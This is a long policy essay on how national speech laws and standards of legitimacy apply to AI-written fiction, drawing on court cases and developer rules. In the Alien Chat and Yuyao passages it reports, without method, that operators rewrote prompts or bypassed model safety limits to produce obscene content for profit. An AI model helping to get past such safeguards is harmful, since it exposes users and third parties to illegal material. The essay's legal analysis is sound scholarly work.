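
1. List the places: where the user is, where the operator and the developer have staff and assets, where the work will appear, and where any real person it depicts lives.
2. Split the work's history into acts (requesting, generating, possessing, publishing) and note who performs each.
3. For each act, check whether any of those countries punishes it and claims to reach it.
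4. Ask whom that country could actually arrest, fine or block.

The place of publication usually matters most, but it is the factor the developer knows least about. An internet address roughly indicates where the user is, but not where the book will be sold. The home of a depicted person matters only if the person is real. In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), Australia's High Court let a Melbourne businessman sue in his home state of Victoria over an article on a server in New Jersey, because people in Victoria had read it.

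### Requesting, generating, possessing and publishing

| Act | Usual position in the seven countries | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting | Rarely a crime in itself | England and Wales: asking for an intimate image of a real adult without consent. India: seeking sexual material about children online |
| Generating | Often lawful if nobody else sees the result | Pakistan: preparing electronic hate speech, or writing words that defile the Prophet. China: producing obscene material for profit |
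| Possessing | Mostly lawful for private reading | Sexual images of children in most of the seven; obscene stock held for sale in England, Japan, India and Pakistan |
| Publishing | Most expression offences apply here | Few, mainly the artistic defences |

Of the four test requests, only request B might be a crime merely to type, and only in Pakistan. A prompt is itself writing, so a detailed outline of a joke about Muhammad could fall under section 295-C before the model answers, and the prompt would remain in the operator's logs as evidence.

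American law protects private possession most clearly. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home. Two years later the Court refused to extend that right to people who supply such material. A user may therefore be entitled to keep a text that a company has no right to send. In England, sending a text to one person counts as publication. Whether an operator "publishes" a scene when its server returns it to the user who asked for it is unsettled.

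### What Yahoo, Google and Facebook settled

In 2000 two French groups, the anti-racism league LICRA and a Jewish students' union, sued Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Yahoo replied that the site was meant for Americans. The Paris judge noticed that the site showed French visitors advertisements in French, and ordered Yahoo to block access to the auctions from France or pay 100,000 francs a day. Experts had estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and perhaps 90% if it also asked users to declare their nationality.

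Yahoo soon barred most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, although it denied that the order was the reason. It asked American courts to declare the order unenforceable. A federal judge in California did so on First Amendment grounds, but in 2006 an appeals court ordered the suit dismissed without a majority ruling on the First Amendment question. *LICRA v. Yahoo* established that a French court would order a foreign service to keep content from people in France, but not whether an American court would help collect the penalty.

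*Google v. CNIL* (2019) addressed whether such an order must apply worldwide. France's data protection authority, CNIL, had fined Google 100,000 euros for removing certain search results about individuals from only some national versions of its site. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law required removal across the member states but not worldwide, along with measures to discourage users in those states from getting around it. It added that national authorities could still order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved.

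Nine days later the same court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019). A Facebook user had called the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". The court held that EU law did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to remove the post and any identical or equivalent copies worldwide, so long as the order respected international law. A copy was equivalent if it conveyed essentially the same message and Facebook could find it without a new legal assessment.

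The cases do not impose a general duty on developers to apply the strictest country's law everywhere. A worldwide order is possible, but a court has to make it, and it will normally concern particular content. Such an order would be hard to extend to a model, because a model can express the same insult in thousands of new ways and a filter would struggle to recognise them all as "equivalent".

### Alien Chat and the meaning of "producing"

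Alien Chat was a Chinese companion app on which members talked to AI characters. Its two convicted makers, whom news coverage calls developers, were operators who built the app on a foreign company's model and wrote its system prompt. In that prompt, they told the model to expect graphic violence and "explicit sexual content", according to South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). Police detained the pair in April 2024, when the app had 116,000 registered users. Examiners sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of the chats, from 141 of those users, as obscene, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026).

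In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted the two makers of an AI chat service of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years and the other to eighteen months. A main reason was that they had rewritten the prompt to get past the model's limits. On appeal, a defence lawyer argued that foreign models at the time tended to give sexual replies anyway, that the chats were private and that users had steered them. Yan Erpeng, a law professor, objected that the makers had at most helped users generate pornography, and that it was questionable to punish them for helping when nobody had charged the users.

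On 3 December 2026 the appeal court upheld both sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene material. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026), a Beijing News report, says that prosecutors had charged only dissemination and the trial court had convicted only for production. If "disseminating" refers to the delivery of text to individual members, an operator in China can be convicted of it even when the chats are private.

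法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes another 2026 case, in which a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, explained the "producing" part more fully. Six people had bypassed a model's safety limits and sold sexual chat and images through an overseas platform. They earned only about 24,000 dollars but received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. They argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had real control over the output. Although the service was hosted abroad, Chinese police could still arrest them.

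Control is a sensible test of responsibility, and a Munich court used something like it in November 2025. It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, partly because the users' prompts had been simple. The case concerned copyright, but by the same reasoning a novelist who supplies the plot, the characters and three drafts bears much more responsibility for a scene than someone who types one line. An operator whose prompt pushes every conversation towards sex bears even more. Neither Chinese prosecution targeted the company behind the underlying model.

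Users answer for what they choose to publish. In March 2026 a Beijing court ordered an unnamed internet user to apologise and pay compensation for AI-generated videos that made false claims about a dead livestreaming host, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). The presiding judge said AI generation was no excuse for failing to check the facts.

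### Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia act against Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply publicly on the social network X. The company also runs the account that posts these replies, which leaves little doubt about who published them.

In July 2025 an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's replies, but not the whole chatbot, for insulting President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Turkish law punishes such insults with up to four years in prison. Officials had identified about 50 posts, according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025).

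Many reports called this the first censorship of an AI chatbot's posts in Turkey, but courts there had already blocked four Grok posts that February. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) counts at least 12 posts blocked on security or public order grounds by August 2026. Their subjects included an allegation that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without the required exam. In September 2025 another court ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, but nobody has enforced it. The three-part test does not accept protecting officials from embarrassment as an aim, so the national security label deserves little deference here.

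Indonesia and Malaysia had a much better reason for blocking Grok in January 2026, because users had made sexual images of real people, including women and minors, without their consent. Indonesia's minister called such images a violation of human rights and dignity, as Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. Malaysia's regulator had first sent two formal notices demanding better safeguards, and it also objected to "obscene" and "indecent" content, according to TechNode Global (2026).

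Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X confirmed new safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February but made access conditional on a written commitment from X, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). The blocks worked as pressure, since both governments got commitments within weeks without winning a court case. They were also crude, because a novelist in Jakarta who used Grok only for prose lost access too. They are weak precedents for request A because the main complaint was about identifiable people who had not consented, while the lovers in a novel are invented.

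### Speech or product in American courts

American courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her teenage son killed himself. He had had long conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the mother's claims, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that such output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by FIRE, a free speech group that criticises the ruling.

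The decision is narrower than that phrase suggests. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's "speech". She also treated the app as a product only for claims about its defects, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*). Under that distinction, a missing age check might be a defect, while a gruesome plot would be an idea. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the question.

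A Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation rules in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the host could not show that the company had been negligent, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. Lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University may produce the next ruling on liability. OpenAI has argued in that litigation that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

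If courts hold that output is protected speech, most injury claims would fail unless they met the strict test for incitement, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. The four test requests are legally safer than most chatbot output because a novelist or playwright who asks for a scene, edits it and publishes it is exercising their own right to speak, whatever a court decides about the model. The uncertainty mainly concerns the company, and it is greatest for role-play that nobody turns into a book.

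### Duties written for AI

China regulates generated text directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make a service provider responsible as a producer of online content, which is consistent with the "producing" convictions. Providers must stop generating illegal content when they find it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues explain that developers must also apply political and ideological criteria when they select training data, and that China in effect shuts out most foreign models, including ChatGPT. An American developer that offers no service in China is therefore mostly outside these rules, but an operator inside China who connects to its model is subject to them.

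China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and its first rules for AI companions, in force since July 2026, ban virtual romantic partners for minors (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026).

India regulates generated works through its rules for intermediaries, the services that carry other people's content. An intermediary is immune from liability for that content if it meets certain duties. Amendments in force since February 2026 require labels on realistic synthetic audio and video, and cut the time for obeying a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three. The labelling duty does not cover plain text, so it does not apply to any of the four test requests as long as they remain prose. It is less clear whether the immunity covers a company whose model wrote the text. The same question arises in the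 United States under Section 230, which protects websites from liability for information that somebody else provided.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). The nudification ban protects people's control over their own bodies and images rather than enforcing a standard of taste, so it doesn't cover an explicit scene between two invented adults. This also makes it a better candidate for a worldwide rule than any country's obscenity law.

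### A story written in Berlin for sale in Pakistan

Suppose a user in Berlin asks an Indian company's writing app, which runs on an American model, for a good-humoured comic story about Muhammad to be sold in Pakistan (request B).

The request is lawful in Germany, and so is keeping the draft. Generating the draft breaks no American law. The Indian operator faces slightly more legal risk, because Indian police can reach its staff. But section 299, on insults to religion, requires malice, which is hard to find when a gentle comedy is sent privately to someone in Berlin.

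Once the story is sold, Section 295-C of Pakistan's Penal Code would apply to it in Pakistan. The people most exposed would be a translator, printer or bookseller there, none of whom took part in the conversation with the model. If the author is a Pakistani citizen, the Code also covers what they do abroad. Germany does not extradite people for conduct it does not punish, so the author is fairly safe in Berlin, but not when visiting family in Lahore. Pakistan could also block the app, as it blocked Wikipedia for several days in 2023 over content it considered blasphemous.

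German law gives the developer no reason to refuse the draft, and Pakistan can't easily enforce its law against the developer. A refusal would mostly deprive the author of a story that a German bookshop could lawfully sell. A warning would be more useful, because the author may not know that selling the story in Pakistan could get a bookseller killed. But if the author asks the app to upload the finished book to a Pakistani store, the operator would be taking part in the publication. It should decline that step even if it helped with the writing.

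If the user had not named Pakistan as the destination, the model would have none of this information, and the same prompt would be an ordinary request from Berlin.

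## Choose the standard by which a policy counts as legitimate

A rule is legitimate if whoever sets it has a rightful claim to do so. The developer in the Berlin example could ignore Pakistan's blasphemy law because Pakistan had no easy way to enforce it, but that doesn't prove Pakistan had no right to object. A developer that sets the rule instead needs some right of its own to do so.

Legitimacy is easy to confuse with legal validity, popular support or the quality of a policy. Section 295-C is valid law in Pakistan even if no legislature should have the power to pass it. Most people in a town might want a neighbour's diary burned, but that doesn't give them the right to burn it. A developer that settled its policy on torture scenes by tossing a coin could arrive at the best possible rule, but a novelist who disagreed would still have no reason to defer to it. Conversely, an elected parliament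 can pass a foolish tax that people ought to pay.

Debates about speech and AI draw on at least five standards of legitimacy, which lead to different answers to request B, the comic story about a prophet.

### Human rights law as the common measure

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate. Under Principle 23, a company should obey the law of each country it works in, but where that law contradicts international human rights, it should "seek ways to honor" those rights as far as it can. The Oversight Board applies this to AI developers, and also reads Principle 19 as making them responsible for helping operators understand when government pressure has shaped a model's answers.

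David Kaye, the UN's special rapporteur on free expression from 2014 to 2020, argued in a 2018 report that social media companies should base their content rules on human rights law. A global company can't follow every national law at once, and outsiders have no say in its terms of service. Most states have already ratified human rights law, and its three-part test provides a method. A company that adopts human rights law can also remind a censoring government of the promises that government has made.

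In one response in the Oversight Board's experiment, Gemini 3 Pro declined a request from Australia for a protest flyer about the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's lèse-majesté laws. The Board warns that a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of why it refused. But a policy of refusing for that reason would fail Kaye's standard, because the law is incompatible with the Covenant.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek objected in 2021 that human rights law is too indeterminate to constrain a company much. A company can reach the answer it already wanted and present it as law. The judges in *İ.A. v. Turkey* split four to three over a single novel, which supports her objection. The three-part test was also designed for states, and a developer has no legislature to pass the laws that the test's first step requires.

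But a vague standard can rule out some answers, especially if the company has to publish its reasoning. The Oversight Board found that Meta should remove a post accusing a Pakistani political candidate of blasphemy, because such an accusation can get a person killed. The body of law the Board applied also protects a joke about a prophet, whereas a rule against "blasphemy content" would have treated the accusation and the joke alike.

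The standard is also less foreign to Pakistan than critics suggest. Pakistan ratified the Covenant in 2010 with a reservation that made free expression subject to its constitution and to sharia, but withdrew that reservation in 2011. Still, the government's ratification does not show that Pakistan's people consent to the standard.

### Self-government, and laws made without the people

A company in California needs a good reason to set aside a law that a country's people have debated, voted for and remain free to repeal. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has made a similar argument against judges who strike down legislation. He argues that people disagree in good faith about what rights require, that a vote gives each of them an equal say, and that no expert has a better claim to settle the matter. If a country's own judges should hesitate to overrule its voters for these reasons, a foreign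 company has even more reason to hesitate.

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo 2024) uses democratic law as a model for AI alignment. A democratic authority makes general rules, and people work out what the rules mean by applying them to particular cases. They can agree on the result in a case even if they still disagree about values.

Laws against speech are a difficult case for this standard. Ronald Dworkin argued that a majority can fairly bind a dissenter only if the dissenter was free to argue against the decision. Punishing the dissenter's opinion therefore weakens the case for regarding the law as self-government. This suggests asking who made any given speech law and whether people can safely campaign to repeal it.

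Section 295-C does badly on both counts. The parliament that passed it in 1986 was chosen in an election from which the military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, had barred political parties. Politicians also cannot freely propose amending it, because they risk being killed. In January 2011 a bodyguard shot dead the governor of Punjab, Salman Taseer, who had called for changes to the blasphemy laws. Two months later gunmen killed Shahbaz Bhatti, the minister for minorities, who had also wanted reform.

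India's section 299 has a better claim to legitimacy. It began as a colonial law, but an elected parliament re-enacted it in December 2023, though more than 140 opposition members were suspended at the time. China's law on heroes and martyrs has hardly any claim, because Chinese voters don't choose their national legislature in competitive elections.

No country's democracy is perfect, and elected Pakistani parliaments have kept section 295-C for decades, probably with most voters behind them. The law therefore keeps some claim to respect under this standard, but only within Pakistan. Pakistanis' right to govern their own country gives them no authority over a reader in Ohio, so anyone who defends section 295-C as self-government has to oppose applying it worldwide.

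### Rules that people with different values could accept

Iason Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from disagreement instead of any particular authority. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People hold different but reasonable beliefs about what is valuable, and no moral theory is about to win them all over.
2. A developer that builds one theory into a model imposes it on everyone who reasonably rejects it.
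3. The task is therefore to find fair principles that people can endorse from within their different outlooks, not to find the true theory and install it.

Gabriel considers several ways to find such principles. One is to look for points on which different traditions already overlap, with human rights as the main candidate. Another is to use John Rawls's veil of ignorance and work out what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. A third is to combine people's views through a fair voting procedure.

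Gabriel later developed the idea with Geoff Keeling in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which criticises the common formula that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. They consider the formula incomplete and think it overlooks the need to justify a model's behaviour to the people it affects. In Request B, for example, "harmless" leaves open whether offending a believer counts as harm. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning models with principles produced by a fair process. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest impartial deliberation as one such process.

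Behind the veil, someone considering request B might turn out to be a Sunni cleric, an Ahmadi, a Christian or an atheist. Each has beliefs that offend some of the others. A rule that lets everyone read and write what they like in private, without forcing it on anyone else, looks like the safest choice.

Many believers would refuse to reason this way. They don't regard the Prophet's honour as one interest to weigh against others, and they would consider a procedure that requires them to forget their faith biased against them from the start. Gabriel could exclude these believers as unreasonable, but the agreement was meant to include them, and including them may make agreement impossible.

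The best answer is that believers can accept the principle's rule about who decides without approving of the joke, and the same rule protects their own preaching from neighbours who find it blasphemous. That should persuade a believer who lives as a minority somewhere, or who might, but it is a much weaker reason for one who is confident of always belonging to the majority.

### Asking the public

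Another approach is to ask people what they would accept instead of imagining it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers kept only the statements that drew support from all the main opinion groups. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. Anthropic trained a test model on the public's version, and it showed less social bias than a comparison model while performing about as well on language and mathematics. The lasting effect on Claude was small, as Anthropic later added just one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

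OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that reached more countries. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and twenty prompts, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choice. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population, and everyone had to be able to read English. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the *Model Spec*, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

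OpenAI changed some of its guidance on political content written for a broad audience. It did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or to allow political content tailored to particular groups, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI noted that participants had judged each answer in isolation, without, for example, weighing erotica against children's safety.

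The argument for participation is that people affected by a rule should have a say in it, and a model's rules affect its users, most of whom will never meet the staff who write them. The weakness is that the company still picks the participants and the prompts and decides which results to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that public proposals are less likely to succeed when they would change higher-authority rules, and that a heavily automated process may not confer enough legitimacy.

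Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking for himself, thinks elected governments express the democratic will much better than a focus group does. He adds that even a wholehearted decision by American voters would not be enough, since the people affected live all over the world. The best defence of focus groups is that no elected body represents all those people. A thousand volunteers cannot authorise a rule for billions, but they can show a developer where its defaults surprise people.

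The method has a more specific limit on blasphemy, because a procedure that keeps only what every group supports will tend to drop any statement for or against mocking a prophet. The developer then has to write that rule alone. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes learning principles from people's reasons as well as their preferences. This might help, because someone who fears a riot and someone who thinks mockery is a sin may vote the same way, even though a draft kept private would worry only the second person.

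### Leaving the decision to the user

The last standard lets the user decide. An adult who reads a story in private mainly affects themselves, people differ about what is worth reading, and nobody else has a better claim to choose for them. The model should therefore do as the user asks unless that would harm someone else.

Developers already accept part of this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells the model to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview" and to let operators make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. OpenAI committed itself to customization and intellectual freedom in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025). Jacob Mchangama, who directs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, defends a similar view under the name "User Empowerment" in *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust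 the regulators*, an article for FIRE. He holds that the harm comes from how people use a tool, so the law should punish fraud and harassment and leave controversial ideas alone.

Individual choice could also mean choosing between models. If one company's model refuses request B, the writer can go to another, and companies that refuse too much will lose customers. Carlsmith likes this in principle but counts only three or four leading companies, because frontier models cost so much to build. Competition also works poorly when customers can't tell a refusal from dull writing. Some alternatives also have their own restrictions. The Chinese model DeepSeek, for example, avoids subjects such as Tiananmen even for users in the West, according to FIRE's article.

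A more basic problem is that users' choices can't settle the default, which applies only when the user hasn't chosen. Someone else must decide what a first-time user gets for a one-line request. Some defaults respect choice better than others, because the model tells users what it has left out and how to change that, but this only narrows the options.

### What people in different countries would allow

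Surveys give some idea of what self-government and participation would produce if everyone had a vote. *Who Cares about Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2021) surveyed 33 countries, including all the comparison countries except China, through online panels of about 1,500 people in most of them. It asked whether people should be able to say certain things publicly or the government should be able to prevent it in some circumstances.

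| Country | Sample | Would allow criticism of government policy | Would allow offence to their own religion or beliefs | Would allow offence to minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,582 | 88% | 78% | 66% |
| Japan | 1,592 | 90% | 69% | 62% |
| United Kingdom | 1,586 | 96% | 63% | 45% |
| Germany | 1,588 | 94% | 53% | 34% |
| India | 1,443 | 67% | 44% | 40% |
| Pakistan | 1,490 | 70% | 25% | 26% |

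Pakistan had the lowest tolerance of religious offence in the survey, although 87% of Pakistanis said it was important that people can say what they want without censorship. The survey weighted the Pakistani sample only by age and gender, and an online panel there probably contains too many educated city dwellers, so the true figure could differ.

People may also hide their views on such a sensitive subject. Skaaning and Krishnarajan checked for this with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Only some people's lists include the sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows how many support it. By this measure, tolerance of criticism of one's own religion was higher than people admitted, by 36 points in Russia and 22 points in Turkey. In Pakistan the gap was only 4 points, so fear of speaking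 openly does not seem to explain much of the result there.

A second round took place in October 2024, again in 33 countries. The Future of Free Speech (2025) combined eight questions into an index. The host of a FIRE podcast, *Is there a global free speech recession?*, said the index was based on responses from about 52,000 people. Norway came first with 87.9 out of 100. The United States scored 80.7 and fell from third place to ninth (*Global Survey 2025*). Pakistan rose by 5.5 points to 57, according to Baloch, but remained near the bottom. People in Sweden, France, Japan and other countries had become more willing to let governments stop criticism of religion.

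Other surveys show the same general pattern. Pew Research Center's *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (2025) surveyed 35 countries, including 40,494 people outside the United States, and found broad support for free speech in principle. Pew's earlier survey of 38 countries, *The boundaries of free speech and a free press* (2015), found that 77% of Americans would allow speech offensive to their own religion. Very few people in any country approved of sexually explicit speech in public.

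According to FIRE's article, fewer than half of respondents in every country in the 2024 survey supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs. This was true even in the United States, where a large majority had accepted the same kind of speech from people in 2021.

### Why a majority does not settle the matter

There are several reasons to doubt that majority opinion makes a rule legitimate. If it did, a developer could stop here and have its model refuse request B for everyone. The model would probably have to refuse request A, the love scene, as well.

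Most of the survey questions are about public statements, while a novelist asks a model for a private draft. More importantly, the answers are preferences about what other people may do. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* warns that counting such preferences automatically would restrict the freedom of the people they concern, and gives beliefs about other people's sexuality as an example. A Pakistani Christian or an Ahmadi would be outvoted every time on whether their own beliefs are offensive.

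Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little. Skaaning and Krishnarajan found a clear correlation (0.55) between public support for free speech and the freedom a country has. People might be getting the laws they want, or they might have come to want the laws they grew up with, and the survey cannot show which. Majority opinion also shifts. According to Reason, tolerance of religious offence among young Americans has fallen 14 points since 2021, but it would be odd to conclude that the right to write satire has shrunk as well.

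A majority standard also requires choosing which majority to count. A worldwide vote would let the most populous countries set the rules for the rest, while separate national votes would abandon the single default. A developer can still use survey results to learn where a story will cause an uproar and where users need a warning, but those results don't give one group of people the right to decide what another may read.

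### Request B in Pakistan and the United States

Suppose one user in Karachi and another in Ohio each ask for a good-humoured comic story about Muhammad, to read at home.

| Standard | User in Pakistan | User in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights law | Write it, because the blasphemy law fails the Covenant's test | Write it |
| Self-government | Some reason to decline, though the law's democratic claim is weak | Write it |
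| Justifiability | Write it for a willing reader, though many believers would reject the reasoning | Write it |
| Participation | Probably decline | Unclear: most people accept such speech, but not from AI |
| Individual choice | Write it | Write it |

Four of the five standards give Pakistan's law no authority over the American user. Under the fifth, participation, the answer is doubtful and depends on how the question is worded. A developer whose model refuses in the United States can't defend the refusal as respect for Pakistani democracy.

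For the Pakistani user, the standards give different answers to whether a public may decide what one of its members reads alone. Under human rights law and individual choice it may not, and the same is true under justifiability for anyone who accepts the veil of ignorance. Self-government and participation could allow it. The first answer seems better for a private draft, because the people who object never have to see it and Pakistanis who disagree with the law can't safely say so. Self-government has more force once the story goes on public sale in Karachi, because a community has some say over what appears in its shops.

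Human rights law is also the most practical starting point for a written policy. The Covenant's text is public, so a user or a government can check the developer's reasoning against it. That is much harder when the developer reasons from its own idea of what reasonable people would accept.

The story is still dangerous to write in Karachi, where even a private draft could bring a death sentence. A developer that considers the law illegitimate could reasonably decline the request there to protect the user. It should then give the danger as its reason, because calling the story offensive would endorse the law and leave the user unaware of the risk.

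## Set a single worldwide default and find out what it suppresses

A single default gives users in Karachi and Ohio the same answer to the same request unless a law, operator or user setting changes it. To choose that default, a developer could follow the strictest law in force anywhere, the law of its home country, or a human-rights standard based on the Covenant.

### The cost of obeying every country at once

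Following the strictest law on every point sounds cautious, but its cost depends on how far the laws overlap. Suppose ten countries each forbid 5% of the creative requests that a model receives. If all ten forbid the same requests, the model refuses 5%. But suppose the bans are independent, so that knowing what one country forbids gives no clue to what another forbids. Each country then lets through 95% of whatever the others have let through, and the share the model refuses is

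1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

In an illustrative case, a model that satisfies ten governments refuses about 40% of requests, although none of those governments wanted to stop more than 5%. With fifty such governments, it would refuse about 92%. The real shares are unknown.

Real laws fall between the two cases. Bans on sexualised depictions of minors overlap heavily, so one rule satisfies most countries while suppressing little that their own laws allow. Bans on insulting a prophet, displaying a swastika or mocking Mao have separate histories and mostly forbid different works.

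The four test requests follow the second pattern. None of the seven comparison countries clearly forbids all of them. The love scene and the comic prophet are riskiest in Pakistan, where the torture scene would probably cause no trouble. A Chinese editor is more likely to cut the torture scene but might welcome an anti-Nazi play. A model that avoided every legal risk in all seven countries would decline or tone down all four.

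A strictest-law default also gives every legislature a veto over fiction in the rest of the world. The harshest laws would have the most influence, even where citizens can't safely campaign against them. The model would also be stricter than most of those laws, because they punish publication and it would refuse even private drafts.

### Home law or human rights

An American developer that used its home law as the default would have its model fulfill all four requests. That default is easy to state, and the company has to obey American law anyway. But the First Amendment limits only what American governments can punish. It protects most sincere neo-Nazi speech as well as the playwright's imitation of it, so a model with no other rule would write both.

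The result also depends on where the company is based. DeepSeek avoids discussing Tiananmen even with users in the West, which is consistent with a default based on Chinese law. A French developer that applied its home law worldwide would extend France's ban on Holocaust denial to countries that have no such ban.

Under the Covenant's three-part test, a state would struggle to justify banning any of the four works. A model with a human-rights default would therefore write all four. Under the Rabat factors, it would also have a reason to treat a recruiter differently from a playwright, since the recruiter means to incite hatred.

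This standard limits what states may ban, but its weakness is that it leaves open what a company should write. No state could justify banning a tasteless joke about a colleague's divorce, but a developer may reasonably keep its model from telling one unprompted. A developer that starts from human rights will still make some choices that the standard doesn't settle, and it should present those as its own.

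| Basis for the default | A: love scene | B: comic prophet | C: torture scene | D: neo-Nazi monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest law among the seven | Decline | Decline | Cut | Decline if in doubt |
| American law | Write | Write | Write | Write |
| Chinese law | Uncertain | Probably decline | Probably cut | Probably write |
| Human-rights standard | Write | Write | Write | Write |

### What developers' rules do with the four requests

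None of the large developers has adopted any of these bases outright. Their published rules combine legal duties with commercial caution and views about harm, and are often stricter than American law.

The clauses discussed here come from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which OpenAI has updated more than once since, so anyone relying on them should check the current wording. OpenAI announced the version of 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared that version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority essentially unchanged.

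Request A fares worst. The 2025 rule on erotica covered text, audio and images, so it applied to a paragraph in a novel as well as to a video. A separate rule let the model translate, paraphrase or correct sensitive material that the user had supplied, as long as it added no more. A novelist who had already written the explicit scene could therefore have it translated, while one with only an outline might get the non-graphic version. OpenAI reasoned that transforming a text adds little risk if the user already has it. That makes sense for dangerous instructions but is less persuasive for a love scene, which gives nobody a new ability to do harm.

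OpenAI's rules for users are less strict than its rules for the model. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, the sexualisation of anyone under 18, and exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent material. They contain no general ban on explicit fiction for adults, so a novelist who sends request A breaks none of the listed rules, even if the model declines. The policies do not define "sexual violence" or state an exception for fiction, so a novelist writing about rape has to guess whether the ban covers depicting it.

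Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 barred people from using Claude to depict sex acts, graphic violence or gratuitous gore. Read literally, it ruled out requests A and C. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should instead weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone is using a story as cover for harmful information. Scenes about lovers or a fictional torturer contain little harmful information, so the two documents suggest different answers to these requests.

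Google's 2025 guidelines for its Gemini app ruled out erotic content and gratuitous violence, "whether real or fictional", but allowed for artistic context. A system prompt that xAI published for Grok in late 2025 placed "no restrictions" on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. Of these companies, xAI came closest to giving the novelist what American law allows. But weeks later, users were making sexual images of real people with Grok, which led Indonesia and Malaysia to block it. Permissive rules for invented characters are defensible only if the developer can enforce the limits that protect real people.

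None of these rules explicitly forbids blasphemy, so request B should pass everywhere. However, Google said it wanted Gemini to avoid "real-world harm or offense", and a model trained to avoid offence may make the prophet less funny.

The answer to Request D depends on how a developer treats words that nobody in the conversation endorses. The 2025 *Model Spec* allowed hateful content only from "an objective point of view", in critical, analytical or educational contexts. In one approved example, the model quotes a Nazi-era slogan, labels it as propaganda and explains the harm. A character in a play can't add that commentary without breaking character. The playwright's best argument is that the play as a whole is critical, but the model may be given only the monologue. OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction if two root rules conflict, which probably works against the playwright in a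 close case.

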